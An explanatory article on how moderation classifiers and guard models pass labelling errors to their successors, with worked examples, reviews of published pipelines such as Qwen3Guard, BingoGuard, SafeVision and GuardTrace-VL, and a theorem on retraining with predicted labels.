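# Feedback loops when moderation classifiers generate training labels for their successors

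## Moderation classifiers and how one generation shapes the next

A moderation classifier is a model that decides whether text, an image or a video breaks a stated policy. Social networks use these classifiers to check posts and advertisements. Chatbot developers use them to check users' prompts and the chatbot's replies, and call them guard models. Most moderation classifiers learn from labeled examples, and in many systems an earlier model supplied the labels.

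Suppose members of a forum write "send him flowers" when they mean that someone should be killed. One of them posts "Time to send the councillor flowers." The forum's classifier was trained on explicit threats, so it gives the post a low score and lets it through. The platform stores the post with the label "acceptable". Months later, its engineers train a new classifier on the stored posts, including several dozen that use the phrase, all labelled acceptable. The new classifier learns from these labels that the phrase is harmless, although the old classifier assigned them without any information about what the phrase meant.

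The forum is invented, but real moderation systems have the same weakness. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the AutoMod filter on the streaming site Twitch, took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had passed and replaced the names of demographic groups with slurs. AutoMod then caught every post. Large language models may also pass harmful text that lacks the usual wording of a threat, and *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples. Flagging all coded language would not solve the problem because, as *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) points out, vulnerable people also use it to protect themselves.

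A generation is one round of labelling data, training a classifier and deploying it. The predecessor is the classifier that labels or selects the data, and the successor is the classifier trained on that data. A model label is a label that a model assigns, often called a pseudo-label in the research literature.

### From policy to verdict

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional way of turning a policy into a classifier. Staff write detailed guidelines based on the policy, annotators use them to label examples, and engineers train a model on the labels. Because the model is not given the policy, it has to infer the rule from what the items labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. If the labels contain a consistent mistake, the model learns a different policy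 from the written one. Outdated labels can have the same effect. When staff revise the guidelines, relabelling the old data is often impractical, so one training set may mix labels based on two versions of a rule.

Some newer models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take the written policy as an input, but they have not made trained classifiers obsolete. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better than these models, and that a large reasoning model is hard to run on all of a platform's content.

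A classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Google's ShieldGemma, for instance, gives the probability that an item violates the policy, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) used a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (harmful items passed as acceptable) but increases false alarms (acceptable items flagged as harmful). The counts below are made-up figures for a classifier that handles 10,000 posts.

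| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| Acceptable | 20 (false alarms) | 9,880 | 9,900 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are harmful, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, about 67% here, and stays low if either is low. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 99.4%, but it is close to useless because a classifier that flagged nothing would score 99%. Harmful content can be even rarer in real traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a sample of prompts sent to OpenAI's models, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats.

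The same arithmetic matters once the verdicts become training labels. The 40 harmful posts mislabeled as acceptable are two-fifths of all the harmful posts the successor could have learned from. Yet they make up only about 0.4% of the 9,920 posts labeled acceptable, so the dataset looks very clean.

A moderation classifier's precision can be much higher than its recall. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several models that label videos at TikTok. On sexually suggestive content, a classifier trained on human labels reached 91.8% precision and 47.0% recall, so most of its flags were right but it missed more than half of the violations. Sending its uncertain cases to a slower model that can consult examples and zoom in on frames raised recall to 75.1% and lowered precision to 88.5%. The test sets held roughly equal numbers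 of violating and acceptable videos. Precision would be lower on ordinary traffic, where a much larger share of videos is acceptable and can trigger false alarms.

### Random and systematic error

The 40 misses in the table could be unrelated errors, or they could all be posts about flowers. Precision, recall and F1 are the same in both cases, but the successor learns something very different from each.

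Random errors occur by chance, regardless of an item's content. Researchers often simulate them by deliberately corrupting labels. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) corrupts each training label independently at a fixed rate and measures how quickly F1 declines. Systematic errors are wrong labels given repeatedly to the same kind of item, such as AutoMod's mislabeling of hate speech that contains no slurs. A low average error rate can hide them. Chen and colleagues report that TikTok's slower model wrongly flagged 8.6% of acceptable videos in the test on suggestive content, but 13.2% in the language group where it did worst.

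The distinction is less clear in practice. A tired annotator may make more mistakes on long videos, for example, and experiments that deliberately corrupt labels don't reproduce such patterns.

### Three routes from predecessor to successor

A moderation classifier shapes its successor most directly by labeling the successor's training data. At TikTok, a large model labels videos offline, and those labels train the much smaller classifiers that work on live traffic. The system accepts a label automatically when the model is confident either way, and sends uncertain cases to people. The practice dates back to at least 2023, when the *GPT-4 Technical Report* described OpenAI using GPT-4 to help label training data for moderation classifiers, with people reviewing the results.

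One verdict can also turn into many labels. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model reviews an image and the software copies its verdict to near-duplicates. This copying doubled the number of ads labelled as violations, but it spreads the model's wrong verdicts as well as its correct ones.

A predecessor can instead decide which items stay in the training set. *Xuanwu* (2026) describes a moderation model whose developers began with about 8 million raw samples, far too many to label by hand affordably. They had other models cross-check and rescore the items, and in one case cut 840,000 samples to a core of about 70,000. Filtering can also affect later classifiers indirectly. OpenAI used classifiers and word lists to remove some erotic documents from GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 later helped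 label data for new classifiers. Filtering mistakes are harder to find than wrong labels, which stay in the dataset where somebody may notice them.

The remaining way a classifier can shape its successor is by influencing which examples people label. A classifier often fills the review queue, the set of items sent to human moderators. Markov and colleagues drew a random sample of production traffic and scored it with their latest moderation model. They then selected some items for human labelling at random, some from those scoring above a threshold, and some from those scoring near 0.5, where the model was least certain. People assigned every label, but the earlier model influenced which examples they saw. Selecting examples this way yielded up to 22 times more harmful examples in rare categories than random sampling would. The post about flowers, which the classifier confidently scored low,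 could have been selected only at random.

### When retraining is a feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that fits all three routes. It draws on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time, and distinguishes five kinds of loop by the part of the system that a decision feeds back into. The relevant kind here is the machine-learning model feedback loop, in which a system's decision modifies the training or validation data behind its future predictions. Validation data are the examples developers use to check a model during development. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) later checked the classification against 27 papers.

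In the standard examples of feedback loops, earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A lender learns whether people repay only if it gave them a loan, and police record crime mostly where they patrol. Moderation filters and review queues have the same effect, but moderation can also create a more direct loop. A borrower eventually repays or defaults whatever the model predicted, while no comparable event settles whether a post broke a policy. Somebody has to judge the post, and when the previous classifier's verdict is used as the label, its successor is trained on a prediction rather than an observed outcome.

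Retraining creates a feedback loop only when a classifier's decisions affect the data used to train its successor. There is no loop if, each month, a platform samples posts at random from all its traffic before any classifier has acted on them, has people label them without seeing a score, and trains the next classifier on the growing collection. The classifier changes every month, but its decisions don't affect which posts enter the collection or what labels they get. Pagan and colleagues call this an open-loop system with memory. If the platform starts adding only the posts that its classifier flagged, it creates a loop, even though people still write every label.

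Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or reduce it. They separately discuss loops in which people adapt strategically to a system's decisions, as posters do when they invent a new code word. This adaptation can happen alongside retraining, and it gives each successor material that its predecessor was not trained on.

### One distillation or many generations

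In distillation, developers train a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, and they may do this only once. *GLiGuard* (2026) trains a guard model on prompts and responses that people had already marked as safe or unsafe. GPT-4.1 then sorted the unsafe ones into 14 categories of harm, and also sorted the unsafe prompts into 11 strategies for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Items marked safe were labeled "benign" by default and were not sent to GPT-4.1. GLiGuard may well have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes, but its own decisions don't go back to GPT-4.1, so those mistakes are passed down only once.

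When labelling is repeated, each model trained on its predecessor's labels goes on to label data for its own successor. *SafeVision* (2025) alternates between fine-tuning an image moderation model and using that model to help clean the dataset. An error that survives one round can then affect the data for the next.

Working systems often fall between the two. TikTok's large model labels data for smaller ones daily, which is distillation. But labels that people correct on appeal also go back into training, and because creators appeal only when a video has been restricted, these corrections cover false alarms and hardly any misses. Google's advertising system also has a partial loop. Stored verdicts help choose the next images for review, while the reviewing model stays fixed after one round of tuning per policy. This becomes a loop over generations only when someone trains a new classifier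 on the accumulated labels. The same is true of the system in *Case as Judge* (2026), which decides new cases by comparing them with a library of old ones. It logs live cases with their recorded labels, and human moderators audit a sample of the log.

The human share, *h*, is the fraction of a generation's new training labels that people assign; models assign the rest. It affects whether errors fade or build up over generations, but it does not show who chose the items to label. In the selection procedure of Markov and colleagues, people labeled all the chosen traffic (*h* = 1), but the predecessor classifier did much of the choosing.

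### Why developers accept the loop

Chen and colleagues report that TikTok spends tens of millions of dollars a month on annotation, and that labelling a video with a model on the company's own machines costs about 7% as much as using a person. Using model labels cut human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. Models are also faster. An annotator needs 35 to 80 seconds per video, while the fastest model takes under two seconds and the slowest takes at most 30. Guidelines often change monthly, and annotators need retraining after each change before they can produce new data.

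Even if human labeling were cheap, there would be too much content for people to label all of it. TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day for these purposes, a small part of what its users upload. For Google's system, Qiao and colleagues had to narrow 400 million ad images from a single month to about 400,000 before even a language model could review them at reasonable cost.

Letting models label sensitive content on their own also spares people from having to look at it. In 2023, OpenAI's precautions for people who labelled such content included compulsory breaks and blurred or greyscale images. Meta (2026), in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the work it wants to hand over, while keeping people on the most consequential decisions. Citing Axios, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content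 review staff with AI* that AI was already doing half of the company's content review by June. If a platform trains on its review records, a shift of that size reduces the share of training labels that come from people, as well as the wage bill.

Developers also argue that the models are better at the job than people. Chen and colleagues list low accuracy and poor consistency among the faults of human annotation. Meta says that in its latest tests its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, sets these figures beside complaints from Meta employees that the systems misread nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta's figures are averages, which can improve while verdicts in one language get worse. The errors in that language are the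 main concern for a successor trained on those verdicts, because they are all biased in the same direction.

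## Published pipelines in which guard models revise their own training data

Several teams that develop guard models have published their procedures for correcting mistakes in training labels. Models do most of the correcting. In some pipelines a later model can overwrite a label, while in others it can only change which examples the next training run uses. People usually step in at the start, at the final test, or when the models disagree. The teams report gains of about 0.5 to 5 percentage points.

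### SOLID, GPT-4 and Llama Guard 3

Researchers were training moderation classifiers on model labels before guard models existed. Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues (2021) did one round of this in *SOLID*. They trained four models, ranging from simple word statistics to the language model BERT, on about 14,000 tweets that people had labelled for offensive language. All four models then scored more than nine million new tweets. The dataset gives the average of the four scores for each new tweet and a measure of their spread, so anyone training on it can leave out tweets on which the models disagreed. Adding SOLID to the human-labelled tweets improved results on a human-labelled test set, especially in identifying whether an insult had a target and who it was.

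OpenAI's blog post *Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation* (2023) describes one procedure for labelling with GPT-4. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same set from the written policy without seeing their answers. Where the two differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons and clarify the policy if it is ambiguous. Once they are satisfied, GPT-4's labels can train a smaller classifier. OpenAI found these labels about as good as those of lightly trained moderators, but worse than those of experienced ones.

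According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta cleaned the training data for Llama Guard 3, a guard model released that year, using labels from both people and Llama 3, the language model on which the guard is based. Both had a lot of trouble labelling users' prompts. Human labels were slightly better for these, especially for borderline prompts, but the paper reports that the full iterative process reduced the noise and produced more accurate labels.

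### Qwen3Guard

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how Alibaba's Qwen team relabelled the training data for Qwen3Guard, its family of guard models. The training set has more than 1.19 million samples, about 41% of them users' prompts and 59% chatbot responses, and mixes human-annotated and synthetic data. To get unsafe responses, the team used base models, which refuse less often because they have had no safety training. It also generated matched pairs of prompts, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat the shared words as a sign of danger.

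Several Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, assigned the first labels to the unlabelled data. The team combined their answers by voting, guided by a small set of human-labelled samples. The resulting labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. If precision and recall were both 90%, one "unsafe" label in ten would be wrong, and the vote would miss one unsafe item in ten. The team does not say whether the guide samples and the validation set were separate, and if they overlapped, the score is somewhat too high. The voting models also all come from one family, so they may well make the same mistakes.

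The team then used another Qwen model to translate material into 15 more languages and checked the translations, partly by hand. The checks assessed translation quality, so a translated text could keep a wrong label from the original.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that one policy would allow and another would ban. The data held few examples of it, and the team created more in four steps:

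1. It split the training set into two equal halves, A and B.
2. On half A it trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one would be stricter than the other on borderline items. It used the validation set to choose the proportions.
3. Both models labelled half B. An item on which they agreed took the label they gave it, and an item on which they disagreed became controversial.
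4. The team swapped the halves and did the same again.

Labelling one half of the data with models trained on the other half stops a model from repeating labels it has memorised. It protects less against systematic errors, because both pairs of models can learn an error that occurs in both halves.

The published account of the second step contradicts itself. The team first reports that doubling the proportion of Safe examples made a model more permissive, shifting some borderline items from unsafe to safe. But a few lines later, the model trained on extra Safe examples is called "Strict" and tends to predict unsafe, while the one trained on extra Unsafe examples is called "Loose" and tends to predict safe. The first statement is more plausible, since training on more safe examples usually makes a classifier predict safe more often. The team probably swapped the two recipes when writing them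 up. The controversial labels would be the same either way, because they depend only on whether the two models' predictions differ. The error matters mainly to someone who follows the recipe to build a strict model and gets a permissive one.

The next step was label distillation. The team again split the data in two and used models trained on one half to improve the labels in the other, with Qwen3-32B, a general language model, as the teacher. The paper does not give the rule for overwriting a label or the number of labels that changed.

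The evidence for this last step is a comparison of the four-billion-parameter guard before and after it. Qwen3Guard can run in a strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts them as safe. Average F1 on seven sets of prompts rose by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode. On seven sets of responses, it rose by 0.50 and 0.76 points, respectively. The strict-mode gain on prompts came entirely from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, where F1 rose by 3.3 points, because the changes on the other six sets cancel out. The team attributes the gains to removing noisy labels but reports no human check of the labels that changed.

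The "controversial" label had a larger effect. On ToxicChat, F1 was 71.1 without it, 80.9 with it in loose mode, and 66.2 with it in strict mode. The team's comparison with rival guards averages the better mode's score on each benchmark, but a platform would have to choose a mode before knowing which would do better.

Qwen3Guard also includes a clear case of a predecessor labelling data for its successor. The generative version classifies whole responses. The Stream version checks each token (a word or part of a word) as the chatbot produces it, so it needed training labels marking where a response turns unsafe. For each token in a response already labelled unsafe or controversial, language models generated several continuations of the text up to that point, and the generative guard classified the results. If it classified at least 85% of them as unsafe or controversial, Qwen3-235B-A22B then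 classified the text up to that token without considering how it might continue. The first token that both models flagged became the boundary, and that token and all later ones received the response's overall label.

The team used human annotations twice in this process. It chose 85% because that figure agreed well with human annotations in a pilot, and it later had annotators mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in a set of responses. On 813 of these responses, the first token that the Stream guard flagged was in the marked sentence almost 86% of the time. The team had removed responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the hardest cases were missing. The successor scored about two points below its predecessor on the standard benchmarks, and the team attributes this to the successor having to judge incomplete text.

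### BingoGuard

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that also grades the severity of a harmful response, from level 1 to level 4. The current classifier picks out the examples it gets wrong but assigns no training labels. To create the training data, chat models rewrote harmful responses at each level, and annotators selected between 273 and 502 per level that fitted the written definitions. The researchers trained a separate generator for each level on part of this material, and the generators then wrote responses at scale. A response from the level-3 generator is labelled level 3, and therefore harmful, without anybody reading it.

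The first version of the guard was trained on one initial response to each query. The researchers then ran it on the generators' responses to the same queries, starting with the most severe. If the guard classified one of these as safe, the researchers replaced the initial response in the training set with it. Some of these apparent misses were harmless, because the generators were imperfect, so two other guard models, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, also classified them. If all three guards classified a response as safe, the researchers put the initial response back.

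This is roughly the opposite of what happened to the forum post about flowers. The guard trains on the examples it missed, now labelled as harmful, so it can learn from them. This works only because the generator labels them independently of the guard. Markov and colleagues also let a model choose examples, but had people label them.

However, the committee of three cannot distinguish a harmful response that all three guards miss from a harmless one, so that response drops out. This could easily happen with milder content, since WildGuard missed 50% of level-2 responses and Llama Guard 3 missed 54% on the team's own test.

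Yin and colleagues ran only one round of replacement, to save time and computing power. For the eight-billion-parameter guard, average F1 on three public benchmarks rose from 82.1 to 84.1. The detection rate rose from 75.9% to 79.2% on a human-labelled reference set that the team kept out of training and used to score classifiers. The paper's text gives gains of 2.8% and 4.0%, which do not match its results table. A three-billion-parameter version gained 1.1 and 0.7 points on the same two measures.

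The public benchmarks are better evidence than the 988-response reference set, which draws on the same human-audited pool as the generators' training examples and so resembles the training data more than outside material would. The reference set's annotators also agreed only moderately on severity, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 on a sample of 200 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

### SafeVision

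SafeVision's loop removes images from the training set while a language model revises the policy that defines the categories. The images came from LAION-400M, a web-scraped collection. A classifier trained on hand-collected unsafe images made the first selection. Four vision-language models then had to agree that an image belonged in its category. The final training set had about 525,000 images.

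In each round, which involves no human labeling, the researchers fine-tune SafeVision on the current data and run it on a validation set. GPT-4o analyses the images SafeVision got wrong and updates the policy if they show content it does not define. SafeVision and three other models then vote on whether each image still belongs in its category under the new definitions. Images whose vote total is too low are removed before the next round.

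The votes have different weights. In round *n*, SafeVision's vote counts for *w*√*n*, where *w* is its starting weight, and the other three models share the remainder equally:

weight of each other model = (1 − *w*√*n*) / 3

If *w* were 0.2, SafeVision would have 20% of the vote in the first round and 40% in the fourth, when it would have twice as much as any other model. The researchers start its share low because the early model has learned from noisy data, and raise it because they expect the model to improve. But the increase depends only on the round number, so a model that had picked up a systematic error would gain influence just as fast as one that had improved.

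*SafeVision* compares three versions of the procedure on part of the data. Updating both the model and the policy raised accuracy from 74.9% after the first round to 80.1% after the third. Updating only the model raised it from 72.9% to 75.2%, and updating only the policy raised it from 53.0% to 56.0%. By the fourth round of a similar experiment, the filter was removing less than 1% of the images, so the voters had largely settled on what to keep, though they could still agree on some wrong labels.

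The evidence is stronger for the finished SafeVision classifier than for the filtering loop. Its main test set went through the same model filter as its training data, but the researchers also annotated 2,863 other images by hand. On these images, SafeVision reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o. That result reflects the whole system, including its training method and later tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rounds of filtering.

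### GuardTrace-VL

Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can be harmful even when the answer is not. For example, the reasoning might include how to open a locked electrical cabinet, while the answer recommends calling a professional. In *GuardTrace-VL*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to check the question, any image, the reasoning and the answer together.

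Three vision-language models from different developers (Gemma, Mistral and Qwen) first labelled each item as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. In the final training set, all three agreed on 4,625 items and split two to one on 4,950. Each gave a different label to the remaining 287, and three safety experts chose the label for those. The guard trained first on the unanimous items, then on the two-to-one items by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one of two given answers. The preferred answer was the majority's analysis and label, and the rejected answer was the minority's.

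The feedback loop is in the third stage, where the trained guard re-evaluated the items labelled by a two-to-one vote. Wherever it disagreed with the majority label, an outside model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, judged which was wrong. When the guard was wrong, its answer became the new rejected answer for that item. This produced 726 hard examples, which were combined with the experts' 287 for a last round of training. According to the supplementary material, Qwen3-VL-Plus also gave the 726 items updated safety judgements, so the loop seems to affect both which items are selected and how they are labelled. Only items on which the guard disagrees with the majority are reviewed, so if the guard has learned the majority's mistake on an item, the wrong label remains.

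The evidence on the referee is mixed. On 150 random test items, Qwen3-VL-Plus matched the experts' labels 96.0% of the time and the three-model vote 95.3%, a difference of one item. On the full test set of 2,000 items, however, Qwen3-VL-Plus averaged only 85.3% accuracy, and on all four parts of the test it had a lower F1 than the guard whose errors it had been judging. Settling a dispute between two answers may be easier than judging an item from scratch. The prompt can also make a large difference. One of the three voters matched experts on 90% of a sample with the team's detailed prompt, but only 62% with the default Llama Guard prompt.

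The last stage raised F1 by between 0.4 and 1.3 points on the four parts of the test. Three experts had audited every test label, although they started from the models' votes. This is better evidence than most of these pipelines offer, but it does not show whether the referee helped, because the last stage added the 726 refereed items and the 287 expert-labelled ones together. Xiang and colleagues report no comparison that separates them.

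### Guard models as labellers in 2026

Llama Guard 3 has since been used to label training data for other classifiers. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used its eight-billion-parameter version to label about 97,000 prompts from public datasets, then trained a set of small classifiers on the labelled prompts. They wanted a guard that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. They used the datasets' original labels only as a sanity check, except that in datasets consisting entirely of harmful prompts, a rule overrode any "safe" verdict from Llama Guard 3.

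The researchers tested the small classifiers on 6,361 items whose labels did not come from Llama Guard 3, the teacher model. The smallest generative model wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for its teacher, so a successor can make fewer errors of one kind than the model that labelled its data. The two performed equally well on adversarial prompts, within the margin of error, and the teacher did better on the cleanest part of the benchmark. The researchers had chosen Llama Guard 3 because it scored highest among several guards on this benchmark. Its macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the categories, was only 0.517, so even the best guard they compared often put prompts in the wrong category.

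Other teams in 2026 used general language models to label the data and compared the results with the datasets' original labels. For Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), one large model relabelled public data and a second checked the new labels. About 10% of the labels flipped between safe and unsafe, and the developers removed some of these items. They attribute the flips to differences in the safety standards behind the original datasets. If that is right, many of the removed items were borderline cases, which a guard also needs to learn. The developers then distilled the finished eight-billion-parameter guard into a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so a guard model was again used to train its successor.

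*DT-Guard* (2026) started from 1.9 million samples and used a language model, GLM-5.1, to relabel them. If the new safety label matched the original, the sample stayed in the data. If not, GLM-5.1 labelled it three more times, as part of a process of voting and expert verification. Repeated runs can expose random errors, but a model that consistently misreads a phrase will probably misread it three more times. If the original label contains the same mistake, the two labels match and the sample stays in the data without these extra checks.

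A dataset's lineage, the chain of models and datasets its labels come from, can also be longer than it looks. *GLiGuard* takes its safe and unsafe labels unchanged from WildGuardTrain and describes them as human-annotated. But according to Yin and colleagues, WildGuard's developers used GPT-4 as a judge to filter out mislabelled items. GPT-4's verdicts may therefore have shaped GLiGuard's data even before GPT-4.1 added the categories.

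The table compares the four pipelines in which the model being trained, or a close relative, revises the training data. Gains are in percentage points, but they come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| System | Source of the first label | What later models change | Where people enter | What passes through the loop | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | People, or a vote of Qwen models | Labels | Guide samples and validation set | Labels | 0.5 to 1.1 in F1, from label distillation |
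| BingoGuard | The generator that wrote the response | Which response to train on | Seed examples and reference set | Selection | 2.0 in F1 on public benchmarks |
| SafeVision | A classifier and four agreeing models | Which images stay, and the policy | Images for the first filter, and a separate test set | Selection, under a changing policy | 5.2 in accuracy between rounds one and three |
| GuardTrace-VL | A vote of three models | Which items a referee sees, and their judgements | 287 split votes and all test labels | Labels and selection | 0.4 to 1.3 in F1, including the effect of expert labels |

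## When later generations correct label errors

A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, and Qwen3Guard's label distillation relied on this. This can happen because a classifier normally fits a rule to all its training labels instead of storing each one, so a wrong label has little effect on the rule if most similar items are labeled correctly.

### An example with 2,000 wrong labels

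Suppose a training set contains 6,000 acceptable posts, 2,000 open threats and 2,000 coded threats like the one about flowers. In one version of the set, a software fault has reversed the labels of 2,000 posts picked at random. In another, the predecessor has labeled every coded threat acceptable and made no other mistakes. Both versions have 8,000 correct labels out of 10,000.

Now suppose the successor gives each post the majority label of the 25 most similar posts. For simplicity, assume those 25 always belong to the same group as the post. In the first version, each has a 20% chance of carrying a wrong label, and the majority is wrong only if at least 13 of the labels are wrong. The chance of that is about 0.037%, or one in 2,700. In the second version, all 25 neighbours of a coded threat have the label "acceptable".

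| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on acceptable posts | about 1,200 | 0 |
| Wrong labels on open threats | about 400 | 0 |
| Wrong labels on coded threats | about 400 | 2,000 |
| Posts the successor gets wrong | about 4 | 2,000 |

The successor removes nearly all the random errors but keeps all the systematic ones. It learns a rule from them, and nothing in the data distinguishes that rule from an actual policy of allowing talk of flowers.

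A majority vote corrects even random errors only when there are enough similar examples. With five neighbours instead of 25, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time, leaving roughly 580 mistakes. A rare kind of harm may have only a handful of examples in the training set, so its labels are the hardest to correct this way.

Many real errors lie between the two extremes. If people had corrected 1,200 of the 2,000 coded threats, 40% of the labels in that group would still be wrong, and the vote of 25 would reduce that share to about 15%. If they had corrected only 800, 60% would be wrong, and the vote would raise that share to about 85%. Voting can therefore reduce errors when they affect a minority of the labels in a group, but it can also enlarge a bias that most of the labels share.

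### A theorem about retraining on predicted labels

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) proved in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* that a model can become more accurate by retraining on its own hard labels, which are yes-or-no predictions without probabilities. The proof uses *n* training items, each described by *d* numbers, and a flat boundary separates the two classes with a gap between them. Each item's true label is +1 or −1. The label given to the model is wrong with probability *p*, which is below one half, independently of the other labels.

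The first classifier is an average of the training items, each multiplied by its given label:

θ₀ = (1/*n*) × Σ *ŷᵢxᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is an item and *ŷᵢ* its given label. To classify a new item, the model adds up the given labels, weighting each by how similar its item is to the new one, and takes the sign of the total. This is a weighted version of the vote in the example. The model then relabels all *n* training items this way, and applying the same formula to the new labels gives a second classifier, θ₁.

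When *n* and *d* are both large, θ₁ is more accurate than θ₀ if *p* is close enough to one half and the number of items falls in this range:

*d*/(1 − 2*p*)² × log(*d*/(1 − 2*p*)²) ≲ *n* ≲ *d*²/(1 − 2*p*)²

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The formula treats the gap between the classes as fixed; a wider gap lowers the number of items needed.

The lower limit exists because retraining can help only if the first classifier's verdicts are more accurate than the labels it was given. The quantity 1 − 2*p* measures how much information the labels still carry, and it falls from 0.6 when 20% of labels are wrong to 0.2 when 40% are. The formula divides by the square of this quantity, so that change raises the number of items needed about ninefold, ignoring the logarithm. Das and colleagues also prove that no other method would work with far fewer items. They are less sure about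 the upper limit, which may come from how they proved the result. With that much data, the first classifier has little room to improve anyway.

Das and colleagues simulated two datasets with the same number of items and the same amount of label noise, but one had a wide gap between classes and the other had a narrow gap. Retraining raised accuracy on new items from 89% to 97.67% with the wide gap but didn't help with the narrow one. In the wide-gap dataset, many mislabelled items lay far from the boundary, where the first classifier could correct their labels.

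A bomb recipe and a question about the weather are so different that a classifier should easily correct a random labeling error on either. But a threat and a news report quoting that threat may differ by only a few words. Retraining is likely to help least with pairs like these, which people also find hard to label.

The theorem covers a single retraining that starts from labels with random errors. The first classifier's errors aren't random, because they concentrate near the decision boundary, and each of its predictions depends on the whole training set. Das and colleagues had to work around both facts to prove their result. A second retraining would start from labels with these clustered errors, so the theorem doesn't guarantee another gain.

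### Retraining only where two labels match

Das and colleagues also tested a more selective method, which they call consensus-based retraining. The model predicts a label for each training item as before, but retrains only on the items where its prediction matches the given label.

Keeping only the items whose given label matches the classifier's prediction can produce more accurate labels than either source alone. In a two-class problem, if 20% of given labels and 10% of predictions are wrong and the errors are independent, both labels are right for 72% of items and both are wrong for 2%. The matching labels are then 97.3% correct, but the other 26% of items are discarded.

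The experiments used label differential privacy, which randomly changes some training labels so that nobody can be sure of any individual's real label. It is a good test of the theory because the errors are random by design. Lower values of a setting called ε mean more noise. The table shows results as percentages for two standard collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes).

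| Dataset and ε | Given labels correct | Predictions correct | Matching labels correct | Share of items kept | Test accuracy before retraining | After retraining on all predictions | After retraining on matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | 32.6 | 59.3 | 76.2 | 31 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 3 | 76.7 | 89.3 | 95.9 | 76 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 3 | 22.4 | 24.9 | 76.1 | 11 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
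| CIFAR-100, ε = 5 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 94.8 | 56 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 59.5 |

In the last row, the model's predictions were slightly less accurate than the labels it started with, but where the two agreed, the labels were almost 95% correct. On a set of news articles with heavy noise, the method raised a small language model's accuracy by 11.7 points.

These gains probably overstate what a moderation team could expect. Two independent mistakes rarely land on the same wrong answer when there are a hundred classes, but they coincide more often when the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", because there is only one wrong answer. The image experiments also used a validation set with correct labels (5,000 images for CIFAR) to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Those labels are outside information that a moderation team would normally need people to supply.

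A model can also memorise wrong labels and repeat them in its predictions. Das and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller network on CIFAR-100 at ε = 4. Before retraining, the larger network's accuracy was 37.5% and the smaller one's was 44.5%. They attribute the gap to the larger network fitting more of the noise. Retraining on labels that matched the larger network's predictions raised its accuracy only to 43.9%. Qwen3Guard guards against memorisation by splitting the data into halves.

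Neither precaution helps with the 2,000 coded threats. Their given label and the model's prediction are both "acceptable", so they all go into the next training set.

### Why a few rounds help and many can hurt

Researchers have studied repeated retraining mostly as self-distillation, in which a student model learns from the predictions of a teacher with the same design. The student usually learns from probabilities, which carry more detail than hard labels. Most of the benefit of self-distillation seems to come from removing noise rather than from this extra detail.

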